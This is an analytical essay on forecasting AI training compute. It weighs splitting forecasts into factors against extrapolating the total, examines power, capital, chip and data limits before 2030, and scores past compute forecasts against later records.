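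In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum (2005) tested splitting forecasts into components on 12 historical yearly series that were subject to conflicting influences, including car accidents and sales of personal computers. Accidents might rise with traffic and fall as cars become safer, and a forecaster can project the two effects separately. Across 800 forecasts of one to ten years, splitting cut the typical error by more than half in the nine series that fully or partly met two conditions: each component had a consistent direction, and forecasters could predict it fairly accurately. Splitting had little effect in the other three series. Most of the factors in AI compute have been rising together, so separating them removes less conflict than it does for accidents.

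Economists have studied a related problem, whether to forecast a total such as inflation directly or from its components. *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights* (Lütkepohl, 2010) explains that, in theory, extra information about the components can't make the best possible forecast worse. In practice, the forecaster has to use limited data to estimate how each component behaves, and the errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit. In simulations with 100 observations, adding components that all behaved alike made the forecasts worse, but adding one or two that behaved differently often helped.

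Lütkepohl found the same pattern in actual unemployment rates. Adding Germany's past rate to a model based only on the euro area's past rate improved forecasts of the euro-area rate. Adding the rates of France, Spain and Italy as well made the forecasts substantially worse than with Germany's alone. Those models used at least 120 monthly observations, while forecasters of AI compute have only a few years of comparable data.

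Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, recommend adding a few components to a model of the total instead of forecasting every component and combining the results. This improved accuracy when they applied it to US inflation. A forecaster of training compute could similarly start from the past trend of the total and adjust it for one or two informative quantities, such as chip sales.

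### The case for extrapolating the total

Much of this evidence favours fitting a simple line to past totals. The line includes every factor, even those the forecaster hasn't thought of, accounts for how they have moved together, and can't count anything twice. In Epoch AI's data, it also has a smaller slope error than the product. The interval for training compute, 3.74x to 4.62x a year, implies a five-year range of a factor of 1.7 either way, against 2.2 for the product. One likely reason is that the total is known for more models than all three factors are.

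Extrapolation also relies less on judgement, which can err in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

Knowing what causes a trend may not improve a forecast of it. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used data on 51 products and technologies to compare a plain time trend with an experience curve, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two methods performed about equally well, even though the experience curve used the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. They performed similarly because production had usually grown at a steady rate. If the logarithm of production rises by r each year, and each unit of that rise lowers the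 logarithm of cost by w, then the logarithm of cost falls by r × w each year. A time trend estimates r × w directly from past costs, without separate estimates of r and w.

Lafond and colleagues argue that a time trend forecasts just as well as an experience curve while production grows steadily, but that an experience curve can also estimate what would happen if a government increased production, provided that production actually lowers costs. Similarly, a line through past training compute can't show the effect of a power shortage or a chip export ban, but splitting the forecast into factors lets a forecaster change the one affected.

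Splitting the total into separate trends also lets a forecaster include an expected change, such as the end of growth in training time around 2027. The benefit depends on whether developers respond by using more chips, which Epoch AI considers possible. If runs stop getting longer two years into a five-year forecast and developers don't compensate, a line through past totals will be too high by a factor of 1.53³, or 3.6, far outside its own range of 1.7. If developers add enough chips to compensate fully, the line will be right, and a forecast that stops the growth in training time but leaves the growth in chips unchanged will be too low by the same factor.

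## Which factors could slow before 2030?

Multiplying past growth rates shows how much training compute developers would reach if nothing ran short. To account for shortages, a forecaster can instead estimate how much of each input one training run could get by a given year, convert each amount into the largest run it would allow, and take the lowest of these ceilings.

Hardware trends still multiply inside each ceiling. The power ceiling, for example, is the watts available times energy efficiency, utilisation and training time.

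### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI used this method to test whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. That pace would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer could get 10% to 40% of the available chips or power.

| Input | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
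|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Signal delays | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, so the 4x trend could continue. It expected power to run short first and chips second.

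The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta used 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4x as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3x as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving it at about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

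Epoch AI expected total US data centre capacity to grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts, with 60 going to other uses and 30 to AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and gave 80% of its share to one training run, the run would get about 8 gigawatts, only a little more than the 6 it needs.

The data ceiling is the least certain. The web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, some 30 times the largest training set known in 2024. A developer who used all of it would also want about 30 times as many parameters, so training would take about 900 times as much compute, or up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video could raise that ceiling, but nobody knows how much text a second of video is equivalent to. Signal delays impose a ceiling because a model's layers must run in order, so extra chips cannot shorten an update below a minimum time.

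A forecast that takes the lowest of several uncertain limits is more pessimistic than a forecast based on any one of them. Suppose power supply and chip production each have a 50% chance of being sufficient for a given training run. If the two are independent, the chance that both are sufficient is only 25%. Epoch AI therefore linked some of its inputs, for example by assuming that when power supply grows quickly, chip production tends to as well.

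One of these links looks wrong. The study assumes a positive correlation between training time and growth in power capacity because developers would train for longer if power were scarce, but that reason implies a negative correlation. A positive correlation pairs long runs with plentiful power and short runs with scarce power, which makes the forecast range too wide at both ends.

The study covered what was technically feasible, but not whether anyone would pay for it. Training compute would have to grow only 3x a year to go from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. At the 5x a year of recent years, developers would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in the spring of 2029.

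### Power and construction

Single sites have grown faster than the study projected. It treated 1 gigawatt as the low end for a site in 2030, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle at 1.037 gigawatts in November 2026. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts in the autumn of 2028.

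The same trend would put 29 gigawatts at a single site by November 2030, about as much as the study projected for all AI data centres in the United States combined. Epoch AI thought a site on one local grid was unlikely to exceed 10 gigawatts, roughly its projection for all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's largest cluster. On this trend, the largest site would pass 10 gigawatts in mid-2029. Growth in the largest site's power will therefore probably slow before 2030, even if builders work as fast as they do now.

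Better chips have raised the limit that power places on computing capacity. The study assumed that energy efficiency would improve 1.28x a year, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* now gives about 1.4x. The higher figure fits the largest sites, where computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year and power 2.3x, which implies an efficiency gain of about 1.43x a year.

Data from Colossus 2 allows a rough update of the study's estimate for a 5-gigawatt site. In August 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts, or about 850 watts per H100-equivalent. If efficiency improves 1.4x a year until 2030, a 5-gigawatt site could run about 23 million H100-equivalents. In nine months at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 4 × 10^29 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, roughly twice the study's estimate.

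Builders can finish a gigawatt site in under two years, but expanding the grid takes longer. In the 2024 study, a new transmission line took about ten years, the wait to connect a new power plant was about five years, and a large transformer could take two years to arrive. Existing plants have little spare capacity. When Amazon contracted for 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data centre, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided the shared costs of the grid.

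Many developers have responded by generating their own power. For Colossus 2, the company then called xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, so they can keep pace with the data centre's construction.

Generating power is affordable compared with buying the chips. The study estimated that building and running gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of a cluster of H100s. It projected that figure would reach 40% by 2030, because price-performance was doubling every two years and energy efficiency only every three. Over six years, a dollar would buy 8 times as much computing speed and each unit of speed would need a quarter of the power, so each dollar of chips would need twice as much power.

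Developers can also spread a run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI have done, and draw on several grids. The distance between sites is a weak limit on such a run, and bandwidth is a tighter one. In the 2024 study, synchronising data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre took 110 milliseconds, which still allowed 240 million updates in 300 days. But if each site had a single 2024 network switch, each update for a 16-trillion-parameter model would take five seconds to send, limiting the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to install many faster switches, which would raise that limit to at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP and cost little compared with the chips.

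### Capital

The study set no limit on spending, but recent costs give a rough idea of one. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a 5-gigawatt site would cost about $190 billion.

That is about a quarter of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together are likely to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. The projection has held up so far, with first-quarter spending of $156.1 billion against a forecast of $155.1 billion. The Next Web (2026) reports that financial analysts' average forecast for 2026 has moved closer to Epoch's, rising from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

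These companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in, but they are nearing the limit of that cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow only 23%. If those trends continue, spending will exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date shifts by about a quarter depending on which years are used to calculate the trend, and it differs widely between companies. Oracle's spending already exceeds its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not until 2028.

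A company can keep building after crossing that line. All five remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its working life, but they increasingly depend on lenders and shareholders. If both trends continued, outside money would have to cover about 28% of capital spending one year after the crossing and 48% after two years.

So far investors have been willing to fund the growth. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five hyperscalers had raised $255 billion from debt and new shares by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025. In August, Epoch AI examined Anthropic's building plans and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's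 *AI scaling*.

If investors pulled back, the effect on compute would be large. Multiplying spending growth of 1.70x a year by price-performance growth of 1.49x gives 2.5x annual growth in compute purchases, the same as the recent growth in quarterly chip sales. The match is partly coincidence, because the five companies also spend money on buildings and other firms also buy chips. If spending could grow only as fast as cash flow, the product would fall to 1.8x a year, and compute purchases would grow about 6x over three years instead of 16x.

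### Chips and memory

The 2024 study projected that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that chips would get 44% faster each year, which together would increase the supply of computing power 1.9x to 2.9x a year. The computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5x a year, somewhat above the middle of that range.

The study also calculated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, so the world would need about 100 million by 2030 if one developer could get a fifth of them. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the total sold will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. That makes chips less likely to hold back a run of that size than they seemed in 2024, but developers who want to keep growing their compute 5x a year will need far more.

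Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply in November 2026, after the memory shortage of late 2025. Developers use these chips both to train models and to serve users. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens from finished models was growing about 10x a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only 3x to 4x. A developer with paying customers waiting may therefore give a smaller share of its chips to its next large training run.

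New factories will do little to ease the shortage before 2030, because a leading-edge chip plant takes four to five years to build. Upgrading an existing plant takes about two years. The largest source of additional supply is the wafers that TSMC now uses for phones and other products. The study estimated that if all of TSMC's advanced capacity went to AI chips, with enough packaging and memory to match, the chip ceiling would rise to between 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

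When one shortage eases, another can limit growth instead. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as the Chinese chipmaker Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing speed per gigabyte of memory will widen from nearly 3x to 9x. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200x in 2026 and 100x in 2028. By contribution share, memory accounts for about 80% of the first gap and about half of the second. Even with as much memory as Nvidia, Huawei would produce only a ninth of Nvidia's computing power in 2028.

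### Data and signal delays

The limits on data and communication have changed less since 2024. Training sets have grown but are still far smaller than the 500 trillion tokens on the web. Reflection AI's Beam, for example, was trained on 23.8 trillion. The study expected text to run out around 2029 if compute kept growing 4x a year.

Developers could have models write new training text and keep only the best of it. Epoch AI estimated, very speculatively, that producing the text would take about as much compute as training on it. Reinforcement learning also relies less on web text, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task. Either approach would let compute keep growing after web text ran out, but the extra compute might not improve models as much as before.

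Moving data lowers utilisation in very large runs, which could start to matter well below the study's estimate of the largest feasible run. Erdil (2024) puts the start of this effect at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of that estimate, and the hard limit from signal delays at 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

### Planned sites as a check

The builder of a site already under construction has usually arranged land, power, chips and money, so the site's planned size reflects all these limits. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Google's Goodnight site to reach 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. It expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

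Epoch AI's dashboard lists Colossus 2, the largest site at the time, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. Hyperion would be about 2.5x as large 14 months later, whereas doubling every seven months would give 4x. The 1.5 million figure is uncertain because other Epoch AI figures imply only about 1.2 million. Epoch AI also reported that month that Huawei's largest site had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and its *Huawei Horinger* puts that site at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Starting from 1.2 million, growth to Hyperion would be just over 3x.

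Epoch AI describes the sites due around the start of 2028 as a return to trend. But its fitted trend reaches about 5 million by then, and Hyperion would be nearly 30% below that. The trend is also uncertain because it rests on ten past records. When Epoch AI varied those records at random within their likely errors, the estimated growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. The planned sites are consistent with growth in the lower half of that range.

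Plans can understate growth because builders keep adding to them. In June, Epoch AI's list of future records had Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and by August it projected 1.8 million for early 2027. Since a large site takes only about two years to build, some of the sites that will open in late 2028 may not be planned yet. A list of planned sites therefore nearly always thins out towards its end, and this thinning is not in itself evidence of a slowdown.

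Plans can also overstate growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Microsoft's Fairwater would be fully operational by September 2027, with the equivalent of 5 million H100s. In the June 2026 list, neither of Microsoft's two Fairwater sites exceeds 0.9 million. Epoch AI thinks delays are more likely than early openings. After reviewing the known candidates, it concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than its trend through 2028.

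### Will growth slow?

Epoch AI argued in 2024 that growth could continue to 2030 because no input would run out before a training run reached 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Events since then have mostly strengthened the argument for power and chips. But the argument is about a 4x-a-year trend, and it shows only that developers could continue that trend if someone keeps paying for it.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2026 online discussion of his essays on AI and compute, expected growth to slow appreciably from 2027. Some of the measurements fit that date. Training runs may stop getting longer around then, which would end the source of about a third of past growth, and the largest companies would by then be relying on outside money. The pause in the record for the largest site also falls mostly in 2027, but Epoch AI expects it to end that year.

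*Slowdown After 2028* puts the change slightly later. It argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then, and that training text will run out around the same time. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that compute growth will slow because investors fund it in steps, and each step takes longer than the one before. Investors don't know what a model a thousand times larger would earn, so they pay for perhaps ten times more compute, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next step. A developer can rent chips worth a few million dollars almost at once, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes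 two to three years, and building a new chip plant takes four to five. The essay estimates that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale.

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, the essay estimates it would reach that amount around 2035, which means average growth of about 1.5x a year. The effect is large because each added year of delay slows growth considerably. At 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the next tenfold increase takes a year longer, growth falls to 1.8x a year, and if the one after that takes another year longer, growth falls to 1.6x.

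Evidence since then counts against the essay's timing, though not necessarily its mechanism. OpenAI's spending on compute is set to triple in 2026. Colossus 2, which cost more than $30 billion, went from no working capacity in February 2025 to more than a million H100-equivalents in about a year and a half, faster than the essay's estimate of two to three years. The essay didn't expect Hyperion to exceed 1.5 gigawatts until late 2029 or 2030, but the capacity Epoch AI now projects for January 2028 would probably need more power than that.

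Investors also seem willing to pay for the next step before seeing the results of the last. The argument would be stronger again if they stopped, or if further growth required new chip plants. Even according to the essay, training compute could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave a larger share of their compute to training.

### What one slowdown does to the product

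Suppose a developer always trains on the same share of the largest site, with constant utilisation. The site's power grows 2.3x a year, energy efficiency 1.4x and training time 1.4x, so training compute grows 4.5x a year. The table shows what happens if some of these grow more slowly, using illustrative rates.

| Change | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5x | 410x |
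| Efficiency slows to 1.25x | 4.0x | 260x |
| Training time stops growing | 3.2x | 110x |
| Site power slows to 1.5x | 2.9x | 75x |
| All three | 1.9x | 12x |

A 410x increase over four years from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would give a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, while a 12x increase would give one of 6 × 10^27. No single slowdown in the table would stop growth, but all three together would make the run more than thirty times smaller.

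Of these factors, the number of sites could best compensate for slower growth in site power. To return to growth of 4.5x a year, the developer would have to use about 1.5 times as many sites each year, reaching five or six after four years. Adding sites would get around a power shortage on one local grid, but not a national power shortage or a chip shortage.

A developer could make up for a chip shortage by taking a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their combined share could grow by a factor of three to five at most. They would have to outbid everyone else to reach that limit, which is hard if they are short of money.

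If chips stopped improving, longer training runs could make up for a little of the loss, because developers would have less reason to wait for better chips. With price-performance flat and algorithms still improving 3x a year, the longest worthwhile run would rise from 8.6 months to about 11. That 27% gain would come only once, while the 1.35x improvement in price-performance would be lost every year.

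## How well have forecasts of AI compute done since 2018?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI compute since 2018. OpenAI's trend from that year was far too steep, while the growth rate that Epoch AI measured in 2022 predicted the compute of later models to within a factor of two. Two forecasts from April 2025 have been too low so far.

These forecasts cover different lengths of time, so their final errors are hard to compare. Dividing each forecast's yearly growth factor by the measured one makes them comparable. A forecast that is ten times the actual value after six years overestimated growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which is a smaller yearly error than that of a forecast that is twice the actual value after one year.

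### OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used to train well-known models rose 300,000x between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays Go. Training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5x a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10x. OpenAI credited the growth partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

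OpenAI wrote that the trend could continue for several more years if companies had enough economic incentive, and that it would be a mistake to be confident of a short-term slowdown. It did not predict a figure for any later year.

Growth slowed almost immediately. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, by OpenAI's figures. If compute had grown 10x a year from there, the largest training run would have reached about 6 × 10^25 FLOP by May 2020. GPT-3, which Epoch AI lists as the largest model at that time, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

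AlphaGo Zero makes the forecast error look larger than it was, because its training compute was unusually large for its time. Excluding such outliers, frontier training compute grew 4.2x a year after 2018, so 10x a year was too high by a factor of 2.4 each year. Measurement error can't explain that gap. OpenAI aimed for its compute estimate for each model to be accurate within a factor of two to three. Even if its AlexNet estimate was three times too low and its AlphaGo Zero estimate three times too high, compute would still have grown more than 7x a year between the two models.

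### The factor that slowed

OpenAI published hardware details for some of the models, which lets us split part of the trend into factors. AlexNet trained on two chips for five or six days. About four years later, Google used 800 chips for 28 days for Neural Architecture Search, a project in which a program designed and tested neural networks. The last column shows Epoch AI's later estimates for frontier models.

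| | AlexNet | Architecture search | Growth per year | Contribution share | Growth per year since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 800 | 4.5x | 70% | 1.69x |
| Training time, days | 5.5 | 28 | 1.5x | 19% | 1.53x |
| Speed per chip, teraflop/s | 1.58 | 4.2 | 1.3x | 11% | 1.41x |
| Product | | | 8.6x | 100% | 3.65x |

Training time and speed per chip grew about as fast after 2018 as before, or slightly faster. The slowdown came entirely from the number of chips, which OpenAI had credited with most of the growth.

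Two training runs are a small sample, and the second was a search that trained 12,800 small networks. That work was easy to spread over many chips because chips working on separate networks hardly need to communicate. A single large language model is much harder to divide. OpenAI had noticed that earlier projects gained little from adding chips, and thought that new methods let projects make use of more chips, "at least for some applications". Those methods did not carry over fully to the models that later became the largest.

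Cost would have stopped the trend even if engineers had solved every technical problem. OpenAI expected cost to limit the number of chips eventually, but considered the absolute limit far away, because the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware and the largest training runs used hardware worth less than $10 million. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018, training time grew 1.5x a year and price-performance grew 1.36x a year, spending on hardware would have had to grow 4.9x a year for compute to grow 10x. The hardware for one run would then have cost about $250 billion by March 2025 and a trillion dollars by early 2026. The most expensive AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost about $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

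OpenAI was therefore right about which factor had driven growth and what would eventually limit it. Its mistake was to compare the limit with current spending, which the trend would have multiplied by almost five every year.

### The rate that Epoch AI measured in 2022

In February 2022, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4x a year since 2010. Notable models include those that are highly cited, set records or are widely used, and they need not be among the largest. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra came out later, so we can use their training compute to test extrapolations from earlier models. The table extrapolates from GPT-3's training compute at several growth rates, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

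| Growth per year | Basis for the rate | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 |
| 4x | Epoch AI, 2022 | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| 5x | Frontier language models since 2020 | 3 | 8 | 100 |
| 6.9x | Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 7 | 30 | 600 |
| 10x | OpenAI, 2018 | 20 | 100 | 4,000 |
| | Epoch AI's estimates of actual compute | 2 | 5 | 50 |

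The 2022 rate gave estimates for these three models that were too low by at most a factor of two. Actual growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was about 4.3x a year. The 5x row is not a forecast, because Epoch AI fitted that rate to data that included some of the models in the table.

Part of this success was luck in choosing which models to count. The successful forecast used a broad sample of models, but a forecaster in 2020 who was interested in the largest models would naturally have used the growth rate of frontier models, which was 6.9x a year. By July 2025, that forecast would have been more than ten times too high.

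A likely reason, as Epoch AI has suggested, is that the largest models were at first catching up with what existing hardware allowed. Growth in language models later slowed for a similar reason. After mid-2020, the training compute of the ten largest language models grew about 5x a year, much more slowly than before, because they had caught up with the largest AI models of any kind. A forecast that extended their earlier growth would have repeated OpenAI's error.

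In May 2024, Epoch AI checked its earlier estimate of 4x a year and found that compute had grown at a similar rate, 4.4x a year, since February 2022. The 90% interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, so these two years of data could not rule out even OpenAI's 10x. Individual models are stronger evidence against 10x, because if compute had grown that fast from GPT-3 onward, Gemini Ultra would have used about 20 times its estimated compute.

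Epoch AI's 2022 growth rate describes only total compute, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether forecasters understood how growth in the number of chips, their speed and training time produced that total.

### The 2025 extrapolation for the largest supercomputer

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* did project separate factors, extending past growth to 2030 from Colossus, the leading system in March 2025. The H100-equivalents in the table are based on 16-bit speed.

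| | H100-equivalents | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7bn |
| Projected, June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14bn |
| Projected, June 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25bn |
| Projected, June 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50bn |
| Projected, June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200bn |

Builders reached some of these levels early. One site passed 1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and another passed 1 gigawatt in November 2026. The projection had put both in June 2027.

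The published figures for June 2026 are also lower than the study's own growth rates imply. At 2.54x a year, Colossus would reach about 640,000 H100-equivalents by then, instead of the published 500,000. Rounding in the projections may explain part of the difference. The next comparison compounds from Colossus because that is more favorable to the forecast.

Epoch AI's data on which site had the most computing capacity start in August 2024, when a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, led with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus passed it a few weeks later with 100,000. The table lists the later records, and its last column shows each one divided by the capacity that compounding from March 2025 would give on the same date.

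| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Record divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | – |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 1.1 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 1.0 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.1 |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 | 1.0 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 1.3 |
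| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 1.2 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1.6 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 1.6 |

The forecast was almost exactly right after one year but well below the record five months later. Its accuracy varies partly because capacity arrives in large steps while the forecast rises smoothly. Colossus 2 was 1.6 times the forecast when it reached 1.1 million in July 2026, but 1.4 times by mid-August, because the forecast had risen while the site had not changed.

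The November figure comes from Epoch AI's dashboard, but its other figures imply only about 1.2 million. With the lower number, the record would be about 1.25 times the forecast. Epoch AI expects its estimates for record sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity only 80% of the time, and within three months of the true date. The forecast has probably been too low, but the exact gap is unknown. Any sites Epoch AI has missed could only raise the later records.

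Epoch AI's June 2026 fit to the record series rises faster, by 3.3x a year, or a doubling every seven months. It reaches about 1.35 million H100-equivalents in early November 2026, between the two estimates for Colossus 2. The fit has been more accurate than the older trend so far, but five months is a short test.

### Chips, power and money at Colossus 2

August 2026 is the best date for comparing factors because Epoch AI gave both computing capacity and power for Colossus 2 for that date. Both studies measure a data centre's peak power. Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on 8-bit speed instead of 16-bit, but both speeds give the same number for Blackwell chips. The table assumes Blackwell chips because the power per unit of computing speed at Colossus 2 is too low for a site full of H100s.

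| | Forecast for August 2026 | Colossus 2 | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 395,000 | about 440,000 | 1.1 |
| Speed per chip (H100 = 1) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Power, megawatts | 790 | 946 | 1.2 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 1,020 | 1,160 | 1.1 |
| Hardware cost | $18bn | about $26bn | 1.5 |
| H100-equivalents per $1 million | 45 | about 42 | 0.9 |

The values in each pair of rows multiply to the same total, about 1.4 times the forecast, apart from rounding. If the forecaster counts chips, faster chips account for about two-thirds of the excess over the forecast. If the forecaster starts from power, a larger electricity supply accounts for a little more than half. If the forecaster starts from cost, higher spending accounts for all of it, and price-performance fell slightly short of its forecast.

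These accounts are compatible because the builder bought chips that were faster than the trend implied and paid more for each one. The cost row is the least reliable. Epoch AI's estimate for the site is $35.8 billion, and the table assumes that this includes buildings at about $10 billion per gigawatt, the figure in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

The choice of sample explains a small part of the error. Using the 2.69x growth rate of company-owned systems would have raised the August forecast from about 770,000 H100-equivalents to 840,000, still well below 1.1 million. The researchers noted that growth rates for company systems would give higher projections.

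The starting point mattered much more. The study lists a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s as the leader in June 2024, nine months before Colossus reached 200,000 chips. If the researchers had extrapolated from that cluster at the same 2.54x a year, they would have expected only about 190,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, which is too low by a factor of almost six. Their data had also missed larger sites. Epoch AI now puts the Papillion site at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, more than three times the capacity of the cluster listed as the leader two months earlier.

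The projection for 2030 could still come true if growth slows. The largest site would need to grow only about 2x a year to go from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to 20 million by June 2030. But to reach that total with 2 million chips, each chip must be ten times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, and Rubin is four times as fast. If chips improve too slowly, builders could still reach the total by using more of them, such as 5 million Rubin chips.

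Anyone who scores the forecast then will also have to convert the units. A Rubin chip counts as almost nine H100s at 8 bits, so the largest site could appear to beat the forecast by a factor of two only because Epoch AI measures capacity in a different number format from the forecast.

### The AI 2027 stock forecast

The *AI 2027* compute forecast is easier to score, because it covers the whole world and does not depend on when one site opens. In April 2025, Dean expected the world's stock to reach 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million had been sold by then. The forecast was about 10% too low, which is a small error given that Epoch AI's 90% intervals for most chip types extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

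The forecast of the stock was close because two larger errors largely offset each other. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled in 2025, which implies that it grew by 13.5 million from about 6.7 million at the start of the year. Dean had started from 8.5 million and expected production of 11 million.

| 2025 | Forecast | Later estimate | Estimate divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at start of year, millions of H100-equivalents | 8.5 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
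| Silicon produced, millions of H100-sized chips | 9 | about 12 | 1.3 |
| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 1.22 | about 1.13 | 0.9 |
| Production, millions of H100-equivalents | 11 | 13.5 | 1.2 |
| Stock at end of year, millions of H100-equivalents | 18 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Growth of the stock | 2.1x | 3x | 1.4 |

Dean overestimated the starting stock and underestimated production, so the errors partly cancelled. Some of the difference in starting stock arises because Epoch AI's figures leave out older chips and several chipmakers' early sales. Leaving out older chips also makes growth look faster. Even so, anyone who checked only the stock at the end of 2025 would have thought the forecast growth rate much more accurate than it was.

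The estimate for speed per unit of area is a rough calculation from Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's sales in the first three quarters of 2025. Nvidia sold chips with the combined speed of about 6 million H100s. Counting both dies in each Blackwell package, the chips contained as much silicon as 5.3 million H100s, so their average speed per unit of area was 1.13 times that of an H100. The silicon figure in the table assumes the same average for every chipmaker.

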